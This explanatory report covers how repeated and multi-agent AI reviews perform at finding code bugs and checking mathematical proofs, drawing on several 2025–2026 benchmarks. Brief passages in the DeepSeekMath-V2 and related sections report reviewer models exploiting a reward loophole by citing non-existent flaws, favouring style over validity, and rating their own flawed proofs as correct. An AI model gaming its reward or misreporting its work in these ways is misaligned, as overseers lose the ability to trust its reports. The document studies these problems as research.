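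CRBugBench's method could fill this gap. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams apply it to their own repositories. A team that records which model wrote each pull request could trace later bugs to the model that wrote the code, then have several models, including that one, review the same faulty changes.

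## Reviewing the same code more than once

The first five findings from Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer in CRBugBench, missed 28% of the public bugs. A team that wants to catch more can have the same change reviewed again, or merge the findings of several instances. Ordinary development also involves repeated reviews, because the developer revises the change after the first comments and someone has to check the new version.

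### Extra passes over an unchanged change

Yang and colleagues tried several ways of using more compute on a review, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public tasks. In the simplest, a second agent improved the first agent's review. In others, three or five agents reviewed the change independently, and an orchestrator (an agent that directs other agents) merged their reviews into one list. One three-agent version used a different model for each review: Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In another, the orchestrator divided the investigation among sub-agents.

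They also tested a single review after changing the prompt from the standard request for only important findings to a request for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity.

The first row of the table shows how many of the known bugs one ordinary review caught within its first five findings. The other rows show the change in percentage points. Costs and times are averages over the two groups of bugs.

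| Arrangement | Bugs humans found before merge | Bugs humans found after merge | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 | 4 |
| Second agent refines the first review | +1.4 | +3.0 | $3.62 | 11 |
| Three reviews merged | +2.4 | +4.6 | $6.31 | 17 |
| Five reviews merged | +4.7 | +4.6 | $9.77 | 25 |
| Three reviews from different models merged | +1.2 | +3.8 | $6.24 | 19 |
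| Sub-agents with divided tasks | −3.7 | +6.0 | $6.44 | 10 |
| One review, comprehensive prompt | +5.6 | +5.0 | $1.59 | 7 |

The five multi-agent arrangements gained 2.8 points on average and cost 3.7 times as much as one review. The comprehensive prompt gained 5.3 points and cost slightly less than the standard prompt. Merging five reviews came closest to that gain, but over 100 pull requests it would catch four or five more known bugs than single reviews and cost about $800 more.

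Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. A gain of 1.4 points is about seven bugs out of 500, and Yang and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

### How merging can lose a bug

Merging may gain little because the reviews mostly find the same bugs, or because the orchestrator discards some of them. The length of the lists makes the second explanation plausible. On the tasks where the reviews found bugs before merging, one review contained 2.7 findings on average. Five reviews would therefore contain between 13 and 14, but the merged list had only 3.4. Many of the missing findings must have been duplicates. The orchestrator dropped the rest, even though a list of 3.4 leaves room for more in the first five.

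The mixed-model results are stronger evidence that merging loses bugs. Opus 4.8 alone found 70.0% of the bugs in this group, at $1.54 per review. The merged list from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sol contained 66.8%, at $5.57 per review. If the orchestrator had kept everything Opus reported, the merged list should have done at least about as well as Opus alone, apart from variation between runs.

An orchestrator may discard real bugs because only one reviewer noticed them, as the majority vote did in the earlier example. Yang and colleagues don't report how many known bugs the separate reviews contained before merging, so we can't tell how many the orchestrator lost.

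This also complicates the comparison between one model and several. In Song's cross-model study, a pair of different models found more errors than two reviews by the author model, but one of the two models was a stronger reviewer. The three models here were closer in strength, and mixing them gained less than merging three reviews by Sol. This is evidence against a large benefit from combining differently trained models. However, Song counted every error that either model found, whereas the orchestrator had to choose which findings to keep. If it tends to keep findings that several reviewers report, it will discard more when the reviewers differ. The mixed lists were in fact shorter than the merged lists from Sol alone.

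Sub-agents did worse on bugs that humans had caught before merging and better on those that humans had missed. One possible explanation, which Yang and colleagues didn't test, is that dividing the work sends agents further into the repository, where they can recognise the less obvious bugs, but leaves no single agent reading the whole change closely.

More sub-agents can also raise the cost without a visible benefit. Claude Opus 5 started nine per run in Anthropic's Claude Code and none in GitHub's Copilot tool. The cost in Claude Code rose sharply, but reviews there found fewer bugs than reviews in the Copilot tool. The two tools differ in other ways, so the sub-agents may not have caused the lower score.

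### Asking for a longer list

The comprehensive prompt probably works because it postpones the decision about what to leave out. A reviewer that suspects a bug but isn't sure may omit it under the standard prompt, whereas the comprehensive prompt lets it include the suspicion and rank it low. Models rank well enough for this to help. When a review contained the known bug, it was among the first three findings 89% of the time.

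The benefit depends on the model, as these changes in recall within five findings show.

| Model | Bugs humans found before merge | Bugs humans found after merge | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.6 | +5.0 | 3.1 to 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +5.5 | +6.0 | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +4.2 | +5.2 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.3 | −1.8 | 6.3 to 10.0 |

Opus 5 already lists more than five findings without being asked, so most of its additional findings fall after the cutoff and aren't counted. Even when the first ten findings count, its recall rose by only 1.2 and 1.6 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers gradually train models to do what users previously had to ask for in prompts. If so, a team would have to retest its prompt whenever it changed models.

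Recall also doesn't measure the time people spend reading the longer list. Over 100 reviews, Sol's comprehensive lists contain about 150 more findings than its standard ones and, counting the first ten findings, catch about seven more known bugs. Merging five reviews adds about 97 findings and catches about six more bugs. Merging therefore gives the developer a slightly shorter list with nearly as many bugs caught, but it costs about $820 more over those 100 reviews, or $15 for each of the roughly 54 findings the developer doesn't have to read.

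Longer reasoning within one review can help too. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna found about 36% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning setting and 57% at its highest, at 23 times the cost.

### Larger gains from merging on SWR-Bench

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from merging. The benchmark has 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers asked for changes in half of the pull requests, an average of 1.9 changes each. In the other half, the researchers found no requested changes and no bugs that surfaced later, so any comment on those pull requests counts as a false alarm.

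A model reviewed each pull request up to ten times without seeing its other reviews. One more call then combined the reports, with instructions to keep valid points and remove mistakes. F1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 15.3% with one review to 20.5% with five and 21.9% with ten. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 19.4% to 23.8% with five. Merging also helped three small Qwen models, and it helped whether the reports came from one model or several.

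Nearly all of Flash's improvement came from recall, which rose from 13.9% to 30.4% with ten reviews. The published F1 and recall imply a precision of about 17%, the same as before. Over 100 pull requests, the merged reviews would find about 29 requested changes instead of 13, and raise about 140 false alarms instead of 65. Zeng and colleagues had told the combining call to filter out errors, but it didn't make the average finding more reliable.

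The reviews varied a lot between runs, which is why merging them could help. Five runs of one model had only 27 correct findings in common, out of roughly 950 requested changes in the benchmark. This understates how similar the runs were, since a finding with a 60% chance of recurring in any other run appears in all four others only 13% of the time.

Differences in the reviewers' ability and setup probably explain why merging helped so much more here than in CRBugBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a weak reviewer that made less than one comment per pull request, so it had more to gain than Sol, which found over half of the known bugs in one review. Flash also received only the description and the changes, while Sol could search the repository and check its own suspicions before finishing.

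The third difference is what counts as an error. CRBugBench counts confirmed bugs, while SWR-Bench counts requests by human reviewers, only 32% of which concern how the software behaves. Most of the others ask for better structure or a different approach, and competent reviewers often disagree about such requests. Ten reviews contain more suggestions than one, so they have more chances to match whatever the human happened to ask for.

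Zeng and colleagues didn't compare merging with a single request for a longer list, so Flash might have reached a similar recall in one pass. Their other results suggest that the prompt matters a great deal. Averaged over three models, F1 was 12.5% with a simple prompt and 18.7% with a carefully designed one. A debate between two agents, one focused on formatting and the other on functional defects, averaged only 9.2%. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a better prompt for one reviewer helped more than dividing the work between reviewers. Merging could still save money, because five merged Flash reviews cost less than one Pro review and scored slightly higher.

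### Following a defect through revisions

In all these experiments, the code stays the same between passes. When a developer revises the code, the next reviewer must also establish which earlier complaints still apply. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *From Static to Dynamic* with MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 tasks from public pull requests in five programming languages. Each pull request went through at least two rounds of review and revision, with an average of 3.8.

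In every round, each recorded defect has one of four states:

- **New:** a reviewer raises the defect for the first time.
- **Open:** a reviewer raised it earlier, and the code still has it.
- **Resolved:** the developer's changes have fixed it.
- **Reopened:** the developer fixed it in an earlier round, but it has come back.

An invented history of the averaging function from earlier can illustrate all four.

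| Round | Code under review | Wrong average for short lists | Crash on an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return sum(values[-n:]) / n` | New | – |
| 2 | The same line, after a special case that returns the reading if there is only one | Open | – |
| 3 | `return sum(values[-n:]) / min(n, len(values))` | Resolved | New |
| 4 | `return sum(values[-n:]) / n` | Reopened | Resolved |

In round 1, the code returns 2.4 instead of 6 for the readings 4 and 8 with n = 5. The developer's first repair works for a single reading but still returns 2.4 for these two. The second repair returns 6 but divides by zero if the list is empty. To stop the crash, the developer restores the original line, which returns 0 for an empty list but brings back the first defect.

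A reviewer that looks only for the crash in round 4 would approve the change. One that remembers why the developer introduced `min` would see that the old problem has returned. A reviewer with no memory could also find the problem by checking the function from scratch, but would label it as new.

### How MCR-Bench scores a review

In each round, the model receives the pull request's description, any linked problem reports, the current changes and the discussion so far. It must list the defects and give the status of each. Another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, checks which findings match the reference list.

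A model built this reference list from the human reviewers' comments. It identified the complaints in each round, then merged those about the same defect and assigned the states. Zheng and colleagues ran the process three times and kept only tasks on which all three runs agreed. Two developers then checked every task, and a third settled disagreements. Requiring the three runs to agree makes the labels more reliable but may remove the most difficult histories.

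Precision, recall and F1 measure whether a model identifies the right defects. State accuracy is the share of correctly identified defects that the model labels with the right state. Suppose a model reviewing round 4 above reports the wrong-average defect, incorrectly labels it "new" and doesn't mention the crash. Its precision is 1/1, its recall is 1/2 and its state accuracy is 0/1.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | State accuracy |
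|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.9% | 63.0% | 55.1% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 56.1% | 54.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 54.1% | 53.2% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.5% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 72.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 47.0% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.0% | 34.9% | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 45.9% | 34.1% | 35.7% | 44.3% |

State accuracy covers only the defects a model found, so it has to be multiplied by recall to give the share of all defects that the model both found and labelled correctly. That share was about half for Claude Haiku 4.5 (63.0% × 79.7%), about 40% for GPT-5.2 and about 15% for Qwen3 Max. Qwen's result may be unrepresentative, since its recall was 14% on C# and at least 37% on every other language, which suggests something went wrong in the C# runs. By the autumn of 2026, these models were no longer among the strongest.

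State errors differ in how much harm they do. The most common, at 38% of the total, was calling a resolved defect new, which wastes the developer's time. In another 22%, the model called an open defect new, which does little harm because the developer still hears about it. In 16%, the model called an open defect resolved, which is dangerous because it could lead someone to merge faulty code.

### Why models miss defects in later rounds

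Four programmers examined the models' errors and sorted the missed defects by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause | Share of missed defects |
|---|---|
| The model stopped mentioning an earlier defect that was still there | 25.1% |
| It overlooked effects in other files | 23.4% |
| It didn't understand what the code was supposed to do | 22.3% |
| It took a partial fix for a complete one | 15.2% |
| It trusted the developer's claim without checking | 6.5% |
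| Other | 7.5% |

Failures to follow the history (the first, fourth and fifth rows) account for 47% of the misses. The failures in the second and third rows account for 46% and would also occur in a single review, so better memory alone would leave about half of the misses. The categories are based only on the outputs, so a person can see that a model stopped mentioning a defect but can't tell whether it forgot the defect or decided it was fixed.

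Recall is also lower because about 65% of the defects in the reference list concern documentation, layout, structure or tests, and a model can't easily guess which variable name a particular reviewer disliked. This can't be the main reason, because recall averaged over the models was only 52% even for defects that cause a major loss of functionality, compared with 40% for trivial defects.

In another respect, the task is easier than an ordinary review, because the discussion already describes the defects from earlier rounds and a model can get credit for some of them by reading the comments. Zheng and colleagues break recall down by language, type and severity, but not by state, so we can't tell how often the models found defects that nobody had mentioned yet. Their recall on those defects may be considerably lower than the averages.

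F1 tended to fall in later rounds. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 65% in round 2, 54% in round 4 and 48% in round 7, while GLM-4.7 stayed near 50% from round 2 to round 9. Few pull requests reach a tenth round, and the scores there are too erratic to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute the general decline to the growing history. But only difficult or contested changes reach a seventh round, so the later scores also come from harder pull requests. Giving a model the same late-round code with and without the earlier discussion would separate the effect of history from that of difficulty.

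Most of the models did worse in two existing review tools than with a direct prompt. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 54.2% with a direct prompt to 31.0% in PR-Agent and 27.5% in Hybrid-Review, which gives the model warnings from conventional code-checking software. The developers of both tools had designed them for a single review, so the researchers had to adapt them.

### Whether revising after a review helps

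Finding errors is useful only if someone then improves the code. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a small test of whether review leads to better code, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which tests decide whether a patch works. Claude wrote a patch, then reviewed it and could revise it. For the review, it received either an ordinary request or a kit of guidance on how to check code.

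On the 44 tasks with complete results, 33 of the original patches worked, compared with 32 after an ordinary review and 33 after a guided one. Reviewing brought no measurable improvement, although with so few tasks the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The guided review took 828 seconds on average and the ordinary one took 597.

The paper also applied guided review to all 500 tasks. The patch passed both before and after review on 405 tasks and failed both times on 85, so review changed the outcome on at most ten. The model altered 86 of the 405 patches that already passed. Some of those edits may have fixed problems the tests don't cover, but others may have been unnecessary changes that someone else would have to check.

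The 44-task comparison is a weak test of independent review because both kinds of reviewer received the author's messages along with the patch. It is closer to a second pass in the session where the patch was written than to a review in a fresh session. The prompts for writing patches also prohibited running tests, the most direct way for the author to find a fault.

### Anthropic's multi-agent reviewer

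Developers sell systems that combine several agents and repeat the review after each revision. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes one for pull requests. Several agents examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A separate step checks the problems they report against what the code does. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts them as comments.

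A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. That is five to eight times what Claude Opus 5 cost per review in CRBugBench, although the pull requests were different. A team can have the system review every new version, which would cost $57 to $95 for an average MCR-Bench pull request with 3.8 rounds. When it reviews a new version, the system closes its earlier comments on problems the developer has fixed. To do this reliably, it has to tell open defects from resolved ones, which models often failed to do in MCR-Bench.

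Repeated reviews can also keep producing minor complaints. Anthropic suggests having the system report only important findings after the first review. This saves developers from repeated discussions of style, but if the first review missed a bug that looks minor, later reviews would not report it.

Anthropic's launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, gives results from the company's own use, which nobody outside the company has checked. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with 7.5 findings on average, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

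That last figure leaves out mistaken comments that engineers ignored without marking, so it doesn't show that precision is above 99%. A correct comment can also be too trivial to be worth reading. The other figures show how much the system comments, but not how many bugs it misses.

They also don't show whether several agents do better than one. Dividing a review by type of problem resembles the sub-agent arrangement that had mixed results in CRBugBench, but Anthropic's separate checking step could make a difference. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a deeper version that also uses a group of agents to find and verify bugs. To learn what the extra agents contribute, someone could run either system and a single Opus 5 review on CRBugBench, then count the known bugs each finds and the comments each gives a developer to read.

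## Repeated checking of mathematical proofs

Merging several reviews of the same code sometimes lost real bugs, because merging required choosing which findings to keep. Proof checks don't require that choice, because if one check shows that a necessary step is wrong, the proof fails, however many other checks missed the error. The reviewer can also point to the faulty step, so someone else can judge the objection.

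A solution can reach the right answer through invalid steps. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) examined 105 solutions that an automatic procedure had certified. Of these, 87.6% ended in the right answer, but two model auditors accepted only 61–68% of the 105. The auditors agreed about which solutions were sound barely more than chance would predict, so their acceptance rates are only rough estimates of how many were sound.

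Identifying the faulty step in a proof is harder than judging whether the proof is correct. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 88.3% of olympiad-style proofs correctly, but only 72.3% when it also had to identify the first wrong step. The first error in a model's proof is often a minor slip that comes before the serious failure, so Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation.

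### When any objection rejects the proof

Suppose one check accepts a wrong proof 30% of the time and rejects a correct one 10% of the time. If each proof is checked three times independently and rejected if any check rejects it, a wrong proof passes with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%, and a correct one fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If half of the proofs are correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 75% with a single check to 96% with three, but nearly three times as many correct proofs are rejected.

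Shared errors weaken both effects. Suppose 20 of every 100 wrong proofs contain an error that this reviewer never notices, and a check accepts each of the other 80 with probability 1/8. One check still accepts 20 + 10 = 30 of the wrong proofs, but all three checks accept 20 + 80/512, or about 20. Suppose also that 5 of every 100 correct proofs use an unusual argument that the reviewer always rejects, and a check rejects each of the other 95 with probability 1/19. One check still rejects 10 of the correct proofs, and at least one of three checks rejects about 19.

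| Checks | Wrong proofs accepted, independent checks | Correct proofs rejected, independent checks | Wrong proofs accepted, shared errors | Correct proofs rejected, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 27.1% | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 57.0% | 20.0% | 38.4% |

With shared errors, going from three checks to eight catches almost no more wrong proofs and doubles the number of correct ones lost.

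A majority vote avoids most of that loss but, as in the earlier example of merged reviews, is more likely than a single check to accept errors that most checks miss. If each check accepts a subtle error 70% of the time, a majority vote of three independent checks accepts it 78% of the time, compared with 34% if all three must accept.

### Pessimistic verification

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three versions of this rule. The simple version runs several checks of the whole proof in parallel. The vertical version cuts the proof into short chunks and has the model examine each one closely. The progressive version combines the two:

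1. The model checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately.
3. It continues with quarters and smaller parts, up to a set number of rounds or down to a minimum length.
4. An error at any stage rejects the proof and ends the process.

Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and a plainly wrong proof may need only one.

One of the datasets, IMO-GradingBench, contains 1,000 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Human graders had marked each solution out of 7, and only those with full marks counted as correct. With progressive checking, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted 18% of the wrong solutions, compared with about 34% after a single check. But it also rejected 15% of the correct solutions, up from 8%.

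Majority voting changed almost nothing in a preliminary test. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that unanimity gave higher precision and majority voting gave higher recall, although its experimenters had predicted that unanimity would win outright.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be errors that the human graders missed. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 of the proofs that GPT-5 had rejected although the dataset called them correct. They judged that nine contained critical errors, nine contained minor ones, and GPT-5's objection was baseless in only two cases. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of 20 objections baseless. The researchers were judging their own method, so an independent check would be useful. GPT-5 also supplied the labels for their third dataset, QiuZhen-Bench, so scores on it measure agreement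 with GPT-5.

Dividing the proof can also make each check more exact. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked each module, assuming the results it relied on were correct. In one olympiad proof, an earlier result said that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second, and the mismatch is easy to see when the premise is written next to the step that uses it.

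Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini up to eight times and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. On 200 competition proofs, the modular method and ordinary checking both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, the modular method found considerably more of the errors than ordinary checking did.

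### Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline

A rejected proof may need only a small repair. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, therefore alternate checking with revision. One model does all the work, with different prompts for writing and reviewing:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to be rigorous and to admit any gaps.
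2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. As reviewer, it goes through the solution step by step and lists every problem.
4. Optionally, it reviews the list and deletes unfounded objections.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks, and gives up if serious problems persist.

The reviewer sorts problems into critical errors and justification gaps. Concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D is a critical error, because the inference can fail: 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. Swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed is a justification gap, because the conclusion may still be true.

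A false alarm does less harm here than under a rule that simply rejects flagged proofs, because the model can respond by explaining the step better. But each revision also gives a wrong proof another chance to pass. If one check accepts a wrong proof 30% of the time, five independent checks all accept it 0.24% of the time. Over 100 different wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes all five checks is about 22%.

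With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. Huang and Yang give the accuracy as 85.7%. They compare this with scores from MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent contests. There, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose its best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Different graders scored the two sets of results, and Huang and Yang offer their printed proofs as the main evidence for their own results.

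MathArena later ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code was released. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. This is stronger evidence that the whole pipeline works, because Huang and Yang didn't run the test.

The researchers didn't measure the reviewer's accuracy. In their experience, it seldom missed critical errors but sometimes objected to trivial omissions. In early runs, they gave Gemini hints to use induction on one problem and coordinates on another. Gemini later solved both without hints, but this took more computation.

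The pipeline failed on the sixth problem with all three models. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile on a board lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. The uncovered square is in a different position in each row, so a tile can be to the left of that square in one row and to the right of it in another.

### Checking the objections in DeepSeekMath-V2

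In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer instead of relying on prompts. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The reviewer had to list the flaws in each proof and predict its score. Its reward depended on how close the prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

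That reward has a loophole, because a reviewer can earn full marks by scoring a flawed proof correctly while citing a flaw that isn't there. So the mathematicians also graded the reviewer's reports, and the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the problems listed in a report were real and justified the score. They multiplied the reviewer's reward by this second model's rating. The average quality rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. But those ratings came from the same second model, so the reviewer may partly have learned to write reports that this model rates highly.

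Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that training improved their reviewers' scores on proofs but didn't make the reviewers better at picking solutions with correct final answers. They conclude that models often reward a proof's style instead of its validity.

Checking objections can greatly reduce the share of correct proofs that the any-objection rule rejects. In the earlier example, suppose a second check dismisses 80% of false objections and 10% of sound ones. One round of review would then reject 2% of correct proofs and accept 37% of wrong ones. Three independent rounds would reject 5.9% of correct proofs instead of 27.1%, and accept 5.1% of wrong ones instead of 2.7%.

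Shao and colleagues used this idea to label new training proofs. The reviewer produced several reports on each proof, and the second model voted on whether the reported problems were real. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reports gave it, or a 1 if no reported problem was confirmed. In the last two training rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

The author model also learned to assess itself. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. The new reward was

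0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-review.

A worthless proof can earn up to 0.24 if the model scores it 0, but earns nothing if the model claims it is perfect.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote and reviewed proofs. It started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight reviews, preferably ones that raised objections, and wrote a revision for each pair. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. If each of the 512 revisions also gets 64 checks, one round takes 32,768 checks.

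Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of six problems at IMO 2025. At the 2024 Chinese olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. If each check wrongly rejected 10% of correct proofs and the checks were independent, only about one correct proof in 850 would pass them all. So the checks must either wrongly reject far fewer than 10% of correct proofs or nearly always agree with each other.

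### Where further checks stop helping

Kong and colleagues measured how much repeated checks differ. They trained a reviewer on experts' annotations and tested it on 94 new proofs, first with one check per proof and then with eight. They rejected a proof if any check raised an objection.

| | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Eight checks, if independent | under 0.001% | 81% |
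| Eight checks, measured | 15.0% | 20.6% |

The checks mostly reached the same verdict, which limited both the benefit and the harm of repeating them. The rule was still worthwhile, because wrong acceptances fell by eight points and false alarms rose by only two.

*TCS-BENCH* (2026) is a set of 300 research-level proof problems in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its checks were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so more checks of the same kind would rarely change the verdict. Critiques by a different model separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC between 0.854 and 0.896.

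*QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing research-level proofs, also reports that separate calls to one model often missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs, though this is an observation and not a measured result. The main cause is probably that the reviewer doesn't recognise the error, whoever made it, rather than favouritism. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found only a small preference for proofs from the grader's own model family after adjusting for the quality that human experts saw in them. Models from different families can also miss the same error. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four such models agreed on an answer marked wrong for six of 198 science questions, though two of those were marking mistakes. This happened on none of 530 mathematics problems.

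### Agreement with human graders

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) uses 48 faulty or partly faulty solutions, made by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two human experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. The paper measures agreement with a version of κ that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

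Agreement between the experts was 0.76, and 85% of their grades were within one point of each other. Every model's agreement with the human grades was below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.66 in the detailed comparison. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, which a reviewer of new mathematics wouldn't have, the best model scored 0.53. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one grades better than another.

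When the models had the reference solution, taking the most common of 16 grades raised agreement by only about 5% on average compared with using a single grade. The experimenters had reduced the models' randomness, so the 16 attempts were probably similar. Changing the task helped some models more. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a justification for every possible grade, then repeatedly rate how fair each one was, giving more ratings to the promising grades. Agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

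Stronger models still mislabel individual steps in many proofs. In *LeanPRM* (2026), four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every step correctly in 72–80% of proofs. The reference labels came from Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, so this result doesn't measure agreement with people.

### Better checking or more attempts

Systems that check and revise also make many more attempts than a model answering once. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of ten, 32 independent attempts will contain at least one correct proof 97% of the time, but a checker still has to recognise it. With the error rates from the first example, 25% of the proofs that pass one check are correct, compared with 75% of those that pass three independent checks.

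MathArena's baseline suggests that the number of attempts alone doesn't explain Huang and Yang's result, since each model had 32 attempts per problem and still scored below 40%. But Huang and Yang's pipeline also used different prompts and gave the model extra reasoning time to improve a draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so some of the gain may come from just letting it continue.

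Huang, Tang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the checks. They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the IMO 2025 problems both directly and in a cycle of checking and revision, then graded its proofs themselves.

| | Direct answer | Cycle with 12 whole-proof checks | Cycle with progressive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
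| Problem 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Problems 2 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 42 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Tokens, weighted by price | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

Both cycles could revise, but the one with progressive checks scored higher and used fewer tokens. This suggests that the quality of the checking made the difference, although four of the five extra points came from a single problem. Both cycles used at least seven times as many tokens as the direct answer, and no baseline used as many tokens on fresh attempts. Revision also lowered the score on Problem 5 by two points in both cycles, and on a second set of 12 problems the model sometimes changed a correct solution into a wrong one.

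Formal proofs allow a cleaner test because Lean, the program that checks them, doesn't make the reviewer's mistakes. In *VERITAS* (2026), a search that built on steps Lean had already accepted added 37 proved theorems with one model and 53 with another. Hiding the rejected attempts and Lean's error messages from the model that proposed new steps reduced the number of proved theorems by only four or five. Most of the gain therefore came from making further attempts and keeping the parts that passed, rather than from feedback on rejected attempts.

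Natural-language systems can also do well without revising in response to objections. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the Nomos system achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam by writing many proofs in parallel, then scoring and consolidating them. Whether objections help may depend on how well the model can use them. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), which tests programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, a Gemini model kept improving over successive rounds of repair. The weaker gpt-oss-120b stopped improving after about three rounds and did better with fresh attempts, given equal resources.
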